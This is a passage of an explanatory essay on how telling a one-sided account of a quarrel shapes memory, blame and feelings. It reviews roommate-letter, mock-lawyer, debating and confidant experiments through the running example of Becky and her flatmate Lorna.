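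A student who remembers both the essay and the message has to decide which one to draw on when writing the recollection. News of a failure may change that decision without changing the memory itself, a possibility that is harder to rule out. The Cologne team similarly thinks that people use a message to reconstruct the past only if they judge it appropriate to use. These experiments therefore show that a listener's response changes what people report when they try to remember, but not that it changes what they have stored.

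### Confirming a view someone already holds

Participants in these experiments were still forming a view, but Becky already had one when she rang Gareth. In 1959, Theodore Newcomb drew this distinction between using other people as "suppliers of new information" and as "confirmers or correctors of old information".

The difference could work in either direction. According to 1970s research that Echterhoff and colleagues cite, people forming an opinion prefer to consult others like themselves, while people checking one tend to prefer someone different. If so, Becky might find "you were right" more convincing from one of Lorna's friends than from Gareth. People who are sure of their own view may be harder to influence, but Becky already leans the same way as Gareth, so his agreement only has to remove a doubt, such as whether the bin bag was fair.

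In *If you agree with me, it must be true*, Masi, Lamers and Echterhoff (2026) tested this kind of agreement directly in four online experiments with 1,342 people. Participants chose between two job applicants five times, and after each choice they saw which applicant their partner had picked. The partner was a computer program posing as a person. It agreed with some participants four times out of five and disagreed with the others four times out of five. Participants then saw photographs of the applicants and quickly chose traits to describe them.

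Agreement made participants feel much more strongly that they and the partner saw things alike. In the first experiment, this feeling averaged 5.70 out of 7 after agreement and 2.59 after disagreement. Agreement had a smaller effect on their view of the applicants. After agreement, participants gave a favourable trait to chosen applicants 84% of the time and to rejected ones 76% of the time. After disagreement, the figure was 78% for both. Across the first three experiments, the standardised effect was 0.36. Agreement didn't change participants' mood, so mood couldn't explain the effect. The effect also remained when the researchers controlled for how much participants liked the partner.

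As in Cologne, no partner was neutral, so agreement may have strengthened opinions or disagreement may have weakened them. In the third experiment, agreement sharpened views of traits that mattered for the job, such as competence, but not of irrelevant ones, such as sentimentality. Gareth's agreement might similarly affect whether Becky thinks Lorna is inconsiderate but not whether she thinks Lorna is funny.

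The fourth experiment came closest to testing memory. Masi and colleagues preregistered the prediction that agreement would have a stronger effect on traits that an applicant's profile had mentioned or implied than on unrelated traits, but the results didn't support it. Only an exploratory analysis found that agreement again made participants' evaluations more consistent with their choices. But participants accepted traits from the profile about as often as unrelated ones, roughly half the time in each case. They seem to have remembered too little of the profiles for agreement to have much effect on those memories.

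Becky remembers a good deal about that Tuesday, including her own conduct. The evidence from job applicants gives some reason to expect that Gareth's agreement would harden her opinion of Lorna, at least compared with what would happen if he argued with her, but no reason yet to expect that she would forget the apology.

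## Writing a complaint about a roommate

The students who described Michael always wrote for a particular listener. In four experiments at Stanford, Tversky and Marsh removed the listener to find out what one-sided telling does by itself. Their students wrote slanted letters, which nobody answered. Tversky and Marsh chose writing over speech because a listener's attention or boredom could have affected what the students remembered.

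### Two roommates and a letter

In the first experiment, 75 students spent five minutes studying a second-person story about their first week with two new roommates. Men read about David and Mike, and women read the same story about Lisa and Rachel. Over six scenes, including a party and a day at the beach, each roommate did nine pleasant things (such as telling funny jokes), nine annoying things (such as spilling red wine on your new white carpet) and nine neutral things. Because these 54 activities were balanced, students had no good reason to side against either roommate.

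After a two-minute break, the experimenter picked one of the roommates and gave the student ten minutes to write about that person. A third of the students wrote to the housing office to complain and ask for a different roommate. Another third recommended the roommate to a fraternity or sorority known for its parties. The rest wrote a neutral account of everything they could remember about the roommate. Twenty minutes later, all the students tried to recall the original story, including what the other roommate had done.

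The complaints were one-sided mainly because they mentioned few pleasant acts. They mentioned no more annoying acts than the neutral accounts did. Students who wrote either kind of letter also added about four judgements of their own, such as "David is a slob", while neutral writers averaged fewer than one.

The letter writers later recalled an average of 4.46 of the nine acts that suited their letter for the roommate they had written about, and 3.87 acts of the same kind for the other roommate. For acts that didn't suit the letter, the averages were almost equal, at 4.03 and 3.95. The slant was therefore only about half an act and narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among students who had written a complaint but not among those who had written a recommendation. Tversky and Marsh suggest this may be because the annoying acts were all inconsiderate, and so formed a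 tighter set than the pleasant ones, or because the story described them as happening to "you".

The students also rated both roommates for messiness, inconsiderateness and other qualities just before the memory test. Those who had complained about a roommate didn't rate that roommate as any messier or less considerate than the other students did. A small difference could easily go undetected in groups of 25, but the result suggests that a slanted memory may not bring a harsher judgement.

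Leaving an act out of a letter also didn't make it harder to remember. Students recalled the acts they had reason to leave out about as well as the same kind of act by the other roommate. Tversky and Marsh therefore found no sign of retrieval-induced forgetting, although other researchers have found it with different materials. If Becky's phone call works like these letters, leaving out Lorna's apology once wouldn't by itself make Becky forget it.

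### Who left the dishes in the sink?

Some students recalled an act correctly but assigned it to the wrong roommate. In the story, Mike leaves a pile of dirty dishes in the sink after breakfast. David's offences include leaving books everywhere, letting his rubbish go mouldy, and borrowing your leather jacket and losing it.

Suppose a student has to write a letter complaining about David. He writes about the books, the rubbish and the jacket, and calls David a slob with no respect for other people. He doesn't mention the dirty dishes in the sink, because Mike left them there. Twenty minutes later he remembers the dishes but not who left them. He now thinks of David as a slob, so he writes that David did it. He couldn't have learned this mistake by repeating it, because it wasn't in his letter.

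In the first experiment, letter writers tended to make more of these errors about the roommate they had written about, but there were too few errors overall to be sure. Tversky and Marsh therefore ran a second experiment with a recognition test, which is more sensitive. They asked 128 yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Lisa play volleyball?", pairing each activity once with each roommate's name. They tested 166 students but excluded 27 who had written unsuitable letters, leaving 139.

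Of the acts that suited their letter, letter writers wrongly assigned an average of 3.14 to the roommate they had written about and 2.56 to the other roommate. Of the acts that didn't suit it, they wrongly assigned 2.96 and 3.00, respectively. This difference also narrowly missed significance, and the pattern of errors didn't differ reliably from that of the neutral writers. Students who had complained also correctly matched more annoying acts to the roommate in their letter (7.2) than to the other one (6.2), but they correctly matched the same number of pleasant acts to each (6.3).

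The student who blames David for the dishes may be guessing rather than misremembering. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* describes earlier work by Ute Bayen and others, which found that expectations influence people's guesses about where something came from but not their ability to remember it. A typical experiment tests whether people remember seeing the word "toothbrush" paired with a bathroom or a kitchen. According to Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, people remember unexpected pairings at least as well as expected ones. A yes-or-no test like the one at Stanford can't distinguish a guess from a memory. The difference may matter less outside the laboratory, since someone who guesses that David left the dishes might still complain about it.

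### Repeated details or a guiding theme

There are two main explanations for why a one-sided letter would slant memory. One is that the writer selectively rehearses the facts that suit the letter. The other is that writing the letter gives the writer a schema, in this case an overall picture of the roommate, such as "inconsiderate slob". When the writer later tries to remember the story, that picture brings matching acts to mind, including some the letter didn't mention, and fills gaps with acts that seem to fit.

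Both explanations predict better memory for annoying acts after a complaint. To tell them apart, a researcher needs people who have repeated the same facts for different purposes, or people who have taken a side without repeating any facts. Tversky and Marsh tried each in turn.

Their third experiment used a murder story in which Ellington Breese, the head of a chemical company, is killed with poison gas, and the suspects are his nephew and his secretary. The story contained seven incriminating and three exonerating facts about each man. Of the 62 students, 37 wrote a prosecutor's closing speech against one suspect, and 25 wrote down whatever they could remember about one suspect. The two groups used similar shares of the incriminating facts, 61% and 66%, so they had practised those facts about equally, but the prosecutors added more incriminating comments of their own.

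The prosecutors later recalled a larger share of the incriminating facts about the man they had accused than about the other suspect. The neutral writers didn't, and the difference between the groups was significant. The prosecutors also made more errors that counted against the accused man, such as attributing the other suspect's clues to him or remembering a harmless fact as suspicious. This is the best evidence in the set that taking a side affects memory beyond the effect of repeating facts.

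In the fourth experiment, 16 students wrote a short complaint about one of the two roommates in a story. They were told to give general impressions and leave out specific events. They then chose five words to describe that roommate's thoughtfulness and rated the roommate on each. Although 81% of them hadn't mentioned any events from the story, the students later recalled an average of 3.8 annoying acts by that roommate and 2.2 by the other. They recalled similar numbers of pleasant acts, 2.4 and 2.1.

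This gap is larger than the one in the first experiment, but it comes from very few people and was only marginally significant in the main analysis. A recognition test at the end showed no slant. The experiment also had no neutral group. A student who writes that a roommate "takes things without asking" has probably just thought of the leather jacket, and Tversky and Marsh accept that they couldn't rule out this kind of silent rehearsal.

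Marsh's doctoral student Andrea Eslick later questioned how well the original design had separated the two explanations. In *The Memorial Consequences of Retellings and Their Underlying Cognitive Mechanisms* (Eslick, 2011), she points out that neutral writers tried to recall everything about a roommate while letter writers recalled only what suited them, so the groups hadn't practised the same material. She had 104 people read about two houses and two restaurants and then write about the good features of one house and one restaurant. Half wrote a lively description with opinions, and half wrote a plain list.

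After 20 minutes, the participants recalled 56% of the features of the places they had written about and 45% of the others. Writing a description instead of a list didn't significantly increase that advantage. People also wrongly assigned features to the place they had written about more often than to other places (6% against 3%), and list writers did this as much as description writers. Those who wrote descriptions embellished the facts more than twice as often as the list writers, but didn't add more embellishments when they later recalled the stories.

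Eslick's results make selective rehearsal look more important and embellishment less so. But they don't rule out the schema explanation, because the people who wrote lists were also picking out selling points. All the key features were also good ones, so she couldn't test whether a theme helps people remember the facts that fit it more than those that don't. In the Stanford recognition test, the extra errors involved only acts that fitted the letter, which is hard to explain by practice alone. Marsh's own review, *Retelling is not the same as recalling* (2007), credits both explanations. But the evidence for rehearsal is firmer, because the case for a schema rests mostly on the murder story and on several results that were only marginally significant.

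### When nobody replies

Despite these uncertainties, the experiments show that a person's memory can become slanted without anyone agreeing with them. If Becky had written to a housing office about Lorna and never heard back, she might still have later remembered more of Lorna's offences.

This seems to conflict with the experiments on Michael, in which people's slanted messages stopped affecting their recall once they heard that the listener had failed to identify him. The Stanford students had no listener's view to share and knew that the experimenter had chosen their side, yet their memories still shifted a little. The results may differ because the Cologne team rated the tone in which people recalled ambiguous behaviour, while Tversky and Marsh counted which clearly pleasant or annoying acts people recalled and who they said had done them. Perhaps choosing what to tell affects which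 events people remember whether or not anyone agrees, while a trusted listener affects how they interpret those events. No experiment described so far has measured both effects.

In either case, a study of agreement needs a comparison group that tells the same side and gets no reply. If the comparison group told nobody, telling alone could explain a difference. A group that tells nobody is useful for testing whether talking about an event helps or harms memory overall. Tversky and Marsh didn't include one, but Harris and McDermott (2025) did in *The effect of social retelling on event recall*. Their participants heard two stories and then retold them as if to friends, retold them as accurately as possible, or didn't retell them. A day later, those who had retold them as if to friends remembered more specific details than those who hadn't retold them, but fewer than those who had aimed for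 accuracy. The three groups added similar numbers of embellishments. Becky might therefore remember more of Tuesday because she phoned Gareth, even if too much of what she remembers is about Lorna's faults.

The purpose of retelling an event also affects how people remember it. In *How Eyewitnesses Talk about Events*, Marsh, Tversky and Hutson (2005) showed 75 people a violent scene from a gangster film. One group then described the events to a video camera, another described their feelings about them, and a third did something unrelated. When they all later wrote down what had happened, major errors made up a larger share of the recollections of the group that had talked about their feelings. The differences shrank when the test gave more cues, such as specific questions or pictures of the characters. Becky probably spent much of her call on how angry she was. She might likewise leave out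 the apology if asked what happened on Tuesday, but recall it if asked what Lorna said before shutting her door.

The roommate experiments still differ from a real quarrel. David, like Michael, was a stranger, and the "you" in the story did nothing wrong. The experiments therefore can't show whether people misremember their own bad behaviour as the other person's, as Becky would if she came to remember that Lorna was the first to insult someone.

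The experimenter at Stanford chose which side each writer took, which avoided a problem in an earlier study by Edith Greene. Her participants read a murder story, chose the culprit themselves and later remembered more evidence against him, but they may have chosen him because they already remembered that evidence better. Assigning the side also made the task less like ordinary complaining, since people who complain about a roommate usually believe what they say. They also rarely write to a housing office. Diaries that Marsh and Tversky collected show that people mostly talk to their peers about recent emotional events, to inform or entertain them. Believing the complaint might strengthen its effect on memory, or it might make little difference because the memory was already one-sided.

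Twenty minutes is also a short delay. According to the schema explanation, people rely more on their overall picture of someone as the details fade, so the slant should grow over days or weeks. Experiments in which people argued one side of a couple's quarrel used longer delays and also measured whom people blamed.

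## Arguing one side of a couple's quarrel

In *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events Over Time*, McGregor and Holmes (1999) had students argue one side of a couple's quarrel as if they were that person's lawyer. When the students later gave their own opinion of who was to blame, they leaned toward the side they had argued, even though they knew that the experimenters had picked it and that their own account was deliberately slanted. McGregor and Holmes call this the storytelling effect.

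The researchers chose the lawyer's role because people in relationships often behave like lawyers, presenting their own or a loved partner's conduct in the best light. Assigning participants a side removed the usual motives for believing a one-sided story, such as wanting to feel blameless.

### Kim, Jim and their lawyers

In the first experiment, 58 students read a 45-line story about a couple called Kim and Jim. Both do things that a reader could interpret in two ways. Early in the relationship, Kim secretly visits her old boyfriend Matt one night and feels a bit guilty about never telling Jim. The story doesn't say what happened on the visit. Later, while Kim is away, Jim has a drink with a woman called Natasha and drives her home. When Kim returns, he blurts out that Natasha kissed him, and Kim says she has had it with him.

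The students had 20 minutes to read the story and list any details that could make Kim or Jim look bad. The experimenters then randomly assigned each student to act as Kim's or Jim's lawyer. The students spent another 20 minutes writing a story to convince an imagined judge and jury that their client was blameless and the other person was at fault. Eleven of them complained afterwards about having to defend the wrong person.

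Two weeks later, the students marked three 15-centimetre lines to show who was more responsible for the couple's difficulties, who seemed to care less, and whose behaviour had done more damage. A mark at 0 put all the blame on Jim, and a mark at 15 put it all on Kim. Kim's lawyers averaged 7.6 and Jim's lawyers 8.7, adjusted for the details each student had listed at the start.

The gap of 1.1 centimetres between the two groups, which had argued opposite sides, is about 7% of the line. Nobody wrote a neutral story, so the experiment can't show how far either group moved. If both moved equally, each moved by about half a centimetre.

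### Two routes from the story to the verdict

Telling a one-sided story could change how the teller assigns blame in two ways. One is that the teller remembers more of the facts that suit the story, and those facts come to mind when judging who was at fault. Similarly, an earlier study of married couples found that partners best remembered the chores they had done themselves and overestimated their share of the housework.

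On the gist route, tellers judge from the gist of their story, such as "Kim never trusted him", without going back to the facts. In an experiment by Pennington and Hastie that McGregor and Holmes describe, mock jurors gave more extreme ratings of guilt when each witness told a complete story than when the evidence came issue by issue, but their memory of the evidence was no more one-sided. Other research suggests that people don't recall examples of behaviour when they judge the character of someone they know well, so Becky can probably call Lorna inconsiderate without first thinking of a particular pan.

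McGregor and Holmes tested in two ways whether the students' verdicts had shifted because they had forgotten the facts against their client. In one test, they gave 18 of the students five minutes to reread their original lists before rating blame. The students had made these lists before taking a side, so the lists covered both people's faults. Rereading them should have reduced the effect if forgetting had caused it, but the gap was 1.2 centimetres among students who reread their lists and 1.1 among those who didn't.

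The other 40 students took two memory tests just after rating blame. They wrote down every detail they could recall against Kim and against Jim, then judged whether ten plausible but false statements about the story were true. For example, one statement was that Kim had eavesdropped on Jim's call, but in the story she had only considered quietly lifting the phone to check whether he was talking to Natasha. Students who remembered more against Kim blamed her more, so the tests measured something relevant to blame. However, neither test showed that students' memories favored the side they had argued.

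These results favour the gist route, but the groups were small. A comparison with 18 people can't show that rereading made no difference, and the memory tests with 40 people could easily have missed a modest slant.

### Six weeks and forty weeks later

McGregor and Holmes suspected that going over the story for 20 minutes had fixed the details too firmly for memory to become biased within two weeks. In their second experiment, 99 students followed nearly the same procedure. About half rated blame immediately after writing, and all of the students rated it six weeks later. At 40 weeks, McGregor and Holmes emailed the 71 students who had email addresses, and 39 replied. The new ten-item blame scale ran from −4 (all Jim's fault) to +4 (all Kim's fault).

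| Time since writing | Students | Blame, Jim's lawyers | Blame, Kim's lawyers | Gap | Details recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51 | +0.67 | −0.74 | 1.41 | Not tested |
| 6 weeks | 99 | +0.51 | −0.20 | 0.71 | 6.7 |
| 40 weeks | 39 | +0.90 | −0.13 | 1.03 | 3.1 |

The students had each listed about 14 details when they first read the story. Among the 22 who answered all three times, the gap in blame hardly changed, at 1.11, 1.17 and 1.15 points. In the table, the gap seems to narrow at six weeks and widen again, but each row describes a different set of students.

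At six weeks, students recalled more details, and accepted more false statements, that suited the side they had argued. This slant in memory statistically accounted for part of the difference in blame. At 40 weeks, students still leaned toward the side they had argued, but the typical student recalled only one detail against each person, and what students recalled no longer helped to explain whom they blamed.

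McGregor and Holmes conclude that the gist route works from the start and lasts, while the evidence-memory route works only for a time. Soon after telling a story, people still remember both sides well. Some weeks later, they have forgotten more of the facts that didn't fit the story than of those that did. Eventually they forget nearly all the facts and remember only the verdict.

The evidence that the verdict lasts is stronger than the evidence for the timing of the two routes. The claim that memory becomes slanted between two and six weeks rests on comparing 40 students in one experiment with 99 in another, and a slant too small to detect in the smaller group could be detectable in the larger one. The students also took the memory tests after rating blame, so those who had just blamed Kim may have found her faults easier to recall.

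More recent evidence also suggests that altered memories may take time to affect blame. In *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* (2026), participants who received misleading information about a professor's physical contact judged his conduct more severely, but only at a later retest. They got that information from someone else, though, not from a story they had told.

Everyone who replied at 40 weeks had also rated blame at six weeks, so they may have been remembering that rating as well as their lawyer's story. An earlier rating can't explain the result at six weeks, because students who had never rated blame before gave much the same answers as those who had.

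McGregor and Holmes also looked for the gist itself. They ended the email by asking whether students remembered anything particularly well, and 27 replied with a short summary of the quarrel. One wrote that Jim seemed nonchalant and "Kim was getting a bad deal". A rater who didn't know which side the students had argued judged that twelve of them blamed Kim, seven blamed Jim and eight blamed neither.

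The summaries correlated about as strongly with the blame ratings the students gave six weeks after writing (0.61) as with their current ratings (0.55). McGregor and Holmes take this as a sign that the students already had the summaries in mind at six weeks. But the students wrote the summaries just after rating blame again, so some may have made up a summary to fit the rating. McGregor and Holmes call the measure exploratory and the result provisional.

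### When tellers doubt their own story

In the second experiment, students also rated how easy it had been to make their case and how convincing it was. Those who gave higher ratings leaned further toward the side they had argued, at all three times. McGregor and Holmes explain this with the psychologist Derek Koehler's idea that people have to assume for a moment that something is true in order to explain how it could be. If the explanation comes easily, they take that as a sign that it's right.

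Among the 36 students with the least convincing stories, the gist route worked in the opposite direction. Those who struggled to defend Kim, for example, seem to have decided that she must be at fault. Yet at six weeks the students' memories still tended to favor the side they had argued, so a student could conclude that Kim was guilty while remembering Jim's faults better than hers. In this group the effects of the two routes roughly cancelled out.

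McGregor and Holmes infer that the slant in memory begins while people are writing, as they select, rehearse and embellish the facts. The schema explanation of the roommate letters is different: the writer's overall picture guides later recall. McGregor and Holmes's inference depends on what these students' summaries were like at six weeks, but nobody asked for a summary until week 40.

The ratings may also partly reflect what students already thought. A student who sides with Kim from the start will find her easier to defend and will later blame her less, even if writing has no effect. The pattern held when McGregor and Holmes controlled for students' initial views, but they measured those views by comparing how many details students had listed against each person, which is only a rough guide to opinion. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to make the story easier to tell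 for some students than for others.

Becky chose her side and probably found her story easy to tell, so the finding suggests that telling it would affect her more than it affected the average student. But if she had faltered when she got to the bin bag, she might have ended the call less sure that she was right.

### Rereading the whole quarrel

In the third experiment, 57 students at Carleton University wrote as Kim's or Jim's lawyer. Two weeks later, they all reread the complete original story just before giving their own opinions. Jim's lawyers still averaged +0.63 on the blame scale and Kim's lawyers −0.76. This 1.39-point gap was about as wide as the one McGregor and Holmes found immediately after writing in the second experiment.

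The result suggests that correcting a person's facts may not change how they assign blame. If Lorna showed Becky the text message about her double shifts, Becky might agree that she had received it and still put nine tenths of the blame on Lorna, because she may not have worked out that share from the facts.

Every group reread the story, so the experiment can't show whether rereading reduced the effect. Rereading also doesn't undo an interpretation. A student who has spent 20 minutes arguing that Kim cheated on Jim may read cheating into the line about her visit to Matt. That student would be using the evidence in a slanted way, whereas on the gist route people don't go back to the evidence at all. The experiment rules out forgotten facts as the explanation but can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

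McGregor and Holmes's case for the gist route rests partly on a personality questionnaire that students had filled in earlier. It measured their personal need for structure, meaning how much they liked clear rules and disliked uncertainty. The storytelling effect was largest among students with a strong need for structure and almost disappeared among those with a weak one. This fits the gist route because a ready-made summary saves people from going back to confusing facts.

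The difference seemed to come mainly from Kim's lawyers. McGregor and Holmes suggest that the story of a lying, cheating man is more familiar than that of a woman who neglects a man for her career, so Kim's lawyers may have found their stories easier to write. The role of personality is uncertain because there were so few students, and no such role appeared in the experiment on real quarrels.

### Real quarrels

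In the fourth experiment, 56 students described a recent incident in which a friend had hurt, upset or angered them. They picked two words for their feelings and rated the strength of each from 0 to 10. The ratings averaged 5.6. The experimenters then assigned them to write about the incident for 20 minutes as their own lawyer, as the other person's lawyer or as an unbiased reporter.

Six of the 19 students assigned to defend the other person refused to write the story. The 13 who agreed may have been unusually forgiving or less upset, so McGregor and Holmes left the whole group out of the analysis. This meant they couldn't compare people who argued opposite sides, as they had with Kim and Jim. The refusals also show how much harder it is to assign people a side in their own quarrel. Becky might well have refused too if Gareth had asked her to spend 20 minutes arguing Lorna's case.

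Eight weeks later, the experimenters phoned the remaining students, read them their original summaries and asked how strongly they now felt the same two emotions. The 18 who had written as their own lawyer averaged 4.7, and the 17 who had written as a reporter averaged 3.1. The difference was barely statistically significant.

Both averages were below the initial 5.6, so arguing their own side doesn't seem to have made students more upset. It may have kept them from calming down further, or writing as a reporter may have helped the others calm down. Every group wrote something, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

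Evidence from marriages suggests that the reporter's task could have helped. *A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal Preserves Marital Quality Over Time* (Finkel, 2013) describes a two-year study of 120 couples, who summarised their most significant recent disagreement every four months. On three occasions in the second year, half of the couples also spent seven minutes writing about the disagreement as a neutral third party who wanted the best for everyone would see it. Their distress about conflicts fell over time compared with that of the other couples. Unlike the Waterloo reporters, the couples who did this exercise also looked for the good that could come of a disagreement and planned how to take the neutral view in future. Even so, writing neutrally could account for some or all of the gap between 4.7 and 3.1.

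The fourth experiment measured feelings, not memory or blame. A person can stay angry about a quarrel while remembering it accurately and accepting half the blame. Hearing their original summaries also reminded students how they had first described the incident, which could have hidden any change in what they remembered unprompted. The experiment gives some evidence that telling one side of a real quarrel affects how people feel about it months later, but no direct evidence that it changes their memory.

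### Later experiments on arguing a side

None of the four experiments appears to have been directly replicated. The closest later research comes from economics and law, where experimenters assign people a side to argue and then test what they believe.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 people at four international debating competitions, which assign debaters to sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters estimated the probability that factual statements about the topic were true, and could win money for accuracy. Those arguing for the motion rated statements that helped their case as 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. After an hour of hearing both sides, the gap was still 5 points. In a test at two of the competitions the next day, most of the gap remained.

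A prize ten times as large didn't noticeably reduce the bias in these factual beliefs. Experienced debaters showed about half as much bias as the others.

The debaters' beliefs had shifted before anyone spoke. Higgins and Rholes found no shift in people who expected to describe Donald but never wrote a message. The debaters, however, had spent their preparation time composing arguments, which may be enough to change a person's mind even if nobody hears them.

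Law students showed a similar bias when Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, randomly assigned them to represent one side of a legal argument in class. Within 40 minutes, their predictions favoured their own side. Reminding them that prediction calls for more neutrality than advocacy didn't reduce the bias.

The effect of taking a side may be smaller than early experiments suggested. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated a 1995 experiment in which people negotiated a settlement in a fictitious trial. In the original, people who knew their role before reading the case took a more self-serving view of it. The repeat largely agreed, but Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that its average effect was about half as large. In their own study, the effect on factual beliefs was about a quarter of a standard deviation. McGregor and Holmes's statistics imply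 an effect on blame of just over half a standard deviation at both two and six weeks.

These studies make it more likely that McGregor and Holmes found a real effect, but they don't test its most striking feature, that it lasted 40 weeks. They also concern policy questions and legal cases rather than a couple's quarrel.

Cognitive dissonance is another possible explanation for the storytelling effect. According to this theory, people feel uncomfortable when they argue for something they don't believe, and change their minds to relieve the discomfort. McGregor and Holmes thought this unlikely because their students couldn't choose which side to argue, and the theory predicts that people change their minds mainly when they feel they chose to make the argument.

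Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the role of choice with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own view ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay. Emphasising that the writers had a choice made no significant difference to their attitudes.

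This supports McGregor and Holmes's view that one-sided writing can change opinions even when the writer has no choice. But it weakens their argument against dissonance, since choice may matter less than they assumed. Their better argument is that students who thought their story was easy to write shifted most. If students had changed their minds to relieve dissonance, those who struggled should have shifted most, because they had more effort to justify.

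Like the students who wrote about their roommates, McGregor and Holmes's students got no reply, so telling the story was enough to produce the storytelling effect. Gareth's agreement could add to it by making Becky's story seem more convincing to her. If he had doubted her, she might have ended up like the students who couldn't make their case, and blamed Lorna less than she did before the call.

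## Confiding in a friend who takes your side

After a real quarrel, people usually tell someone they are close to, who answers them, unlike the imagined jury that McGregor and Holmes's students wrote for. In *Validation of Negativity*, Lemay, Ryan and colleagues (2020) report seven studies of these conversations. They call the listener a confidant and the other party to the conflict an adversary, so Gareth is Becky's confidant and Lorna is her adversary.

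In their model, confidants who feel close to the teller want to be responsive, which means showing understanding and care, so they validate the teller's negativity toward the adversary. The teller sees this validation as responsive and keeps confiding in them. But the teller also comes to think less of the adversary's morals, and becomes less willing to forgive and less committed to the relationship with the adversary. If the model is right, Gareth's support makes Becky less likely to make up with Lorna and more likely to ring him the next time she and Lorna have a row.

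Three of the seven studies were cross-sectional, so the researchers measured everything at one time and looked for correlations. Three were experiments, and in the other the researchers observed people's behaviour. Lemay and colleagues report that the results support the model. None of the studies was a diary study, which could have followed one quarrel across several conversations, so the idea that people keep returning to confidants who make their conflicts worse has less support than the separate links in the model. The researchers measured people's attitudes to their adversaries, not their memories of what had happened.

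### Why friends take sides

Joshua Ryan, one of the team, tested the start of the chain in a thesis that Lemay supervised, *Cognitive and Behavioral Biases Toward Close Partners in Conflict with Others* (2019). Participants read a short description of one person hurting or upsetting another, and imagined someone close to them as the culprit, the victim, or neither. When the victim was someone close rather than a stranger, participants blamed the culprit more, expressed more blame toward the culprit, and expressed less blame toward the victim.

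In a second study, participants recalled real conflicts that involved someone they knew. They again put extra blame on people who had hurt a close partner, but not on people who had hurt a more distant one. The more they empathised with a close partner, the less they blamed that partner. Participants who blamed the partner less also described the partner more kindly and the adversary more harshly, and offered more comfort and validation.

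The evidence that closeness increases blame is experimental for imagined conflicts and correlational for real ones. People might side with a friend because they have heard only the friend's version. The studies of imagined conflicts rule this out, because everyone read a description of the conflict, but it could still explain the findings on real conflicts. Those findings could also arise because a friend who did little wrong is easier both to empathise with and to defend.

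Ryan measured both the blame people expressed and the blame they privately assigned, and both increased. Gareth may therefore mean it when he says Lorna was out of order, which would make him more convincing to Becky.

Taking a friend's side may also strengthen the friendship, which would help explain why people confide in the same listener again. In two surveys reported in *Interpersonal Chemistry through Negativity* (2006), people recalled sharing more negative than positive attitudes about others with their closest friends. An experiment in the same paper found that discovering that a stranger shared their dislike of someone predicted people's liking for the stranger more strongly than discovering a shared positive attitude did.

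### What happens to the view of the adversary

*The dark side of supportive relationships*, an article for general readers by Lemay and Gelfand in The Conversation, reports that 56% of people whose partners had taken their side said they avoided the adversary, compared with 19% of people whose partners hadn't. Those with partners on their side were also more likely to try to live as if the adversary didn't exist (41% against 15%) and to want the adversary "hurt and miserable" (20% against 6%).

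All three percentages were roughly three times as high among people whose partners had sided with them. But Lemay and Gelfand don't tie the figures to any one of the seven studies, and the comparison doesn't by itself show that the partner's response caused the difference. Partners probably agree more readily when the adversary has behaved badly, and people have better reason to avoid such an adversary. Someone who already hates a co-worker may also tell a harsher story, which attracts more agreement. An experiment can deal with both problems if the experimenter decides how the confidant responds. The three experiments in the set are therefore better evidence than the percentages on whether validation does harm, and the percentages are a poor guide to how much harm it does.

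Avoidance isn't always a bad result, either. Lemay and Gelfand consider it harmful because it gets in the way of resolving conflicts. But for someone whose flatmate is bullying them, a friend's encouragement to keep away might be the most useful part of the call. Whether Becky would be better off forgiving Lorna depends on what Lorna is like, and Gareth can't judge that from one side of the story.

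Thinking less of the adversary is also different from changing one's mind about how much they were to blame. Becky could decide that Lorna is selfish and still put only two thirds of the blame for Tuesday on her.

### Whether the listener is paying attention

Research on attentive and distracted listeners deals with memory more directly, although it measures how much speakers remember, not whose side their memory favours. In a 1998 experiment by Pasupathi, Stallworth and Murdoch, which Tversky and Marsh cite, people watched short film excerpts. Some then described them to an attentive listener, some to a distracted listener, and some to nobody. Those with attentive listeners later remembered more than those with distracted listeners, who remembered about as much as those who had described the excerpts to nobody.

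The difference may begin with what people say. *Remembering conversation in group settings* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024), citing work by Pasupathi and Hoyt, reports that speakers tell a distracted listener less and change what they tell. They don't rehearse the details they leave out. If Gareth had been half watching television, Becky might have given him two sentences about the pans and rehearsed very little of her story.

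A more recent experiment makes the long-term benefit look less certain. For *Listeners' Effects on Autobiographical Memory for Recent Events*, Grysman, Baime and Cantor (2023) recruited 128 pairs of friends. One friend told the other about a recent bad experience over a video call, and the experimenters randomly assigned the listener to be attentive or distracted. Speakers recalled more during the call if their friend was attentive. About four weeks later, attentive listeners remembered more of the conversation than distracted ones, but speakers with attentive listeners no longer had a detectable advantage.

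The two experiments' results may differ because people know their own bad experiences much better than a film they have seen once. They have probably gone over those experiences before the call and will do so again afterwards, so one good listener makes less difference. Participants in the later study were also asked about the conversation, not only the event behind it. That study is closer to Becky's case, and it suggests that Gareth's attention would draw more out of her on Tuesday night without leaving her with a fuller memory a month later.

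Neither experiment measured whether the extra details were balanced, and nobody seems to have tested whether attention makes a one-sided story fairer. An attentive friend gives Becky a reason to say more, but she still chooses what to say, and she will probably say more about the pans. She might mention the text message if the call went on long enough.

### When friends pass the story on

Gareth listened closely and can now tell other people a version of what happened on Tuesday. In *The serial reproduction of conflict*, Lee, Gelfand and Kashima (2014) studied how an account of a dispute changes as people pass it on. They used Bartlett's method of serial reproduction, in which one person retells a story to a second, who retells that version to a third, and so on.

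The 196 students formed 49 chains of four. The first student in each chain read about a dispute between two groups over a party, trash, parking and a soccer game. Each group was at fault on one of the first two issues, and blame for the other two was ambiguous. Readers in a pretest had blamed the groups equally. In 24 chains, the groups came from different cities and had no connection to the reader. In the other 25, the text was the same except that one group was the reader's friends. Each student typed a version for the next person and then rated the two groups. Nobody told the students to slant the story or told them whether they were reading the original.

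The table shows the averages for the first and last students in the chains. In the neutral chains, "the friends" means the group from the city that the friends replaced. On the two scales from 1 to 9, the midpoint of 5 means the student treated both groups alike.

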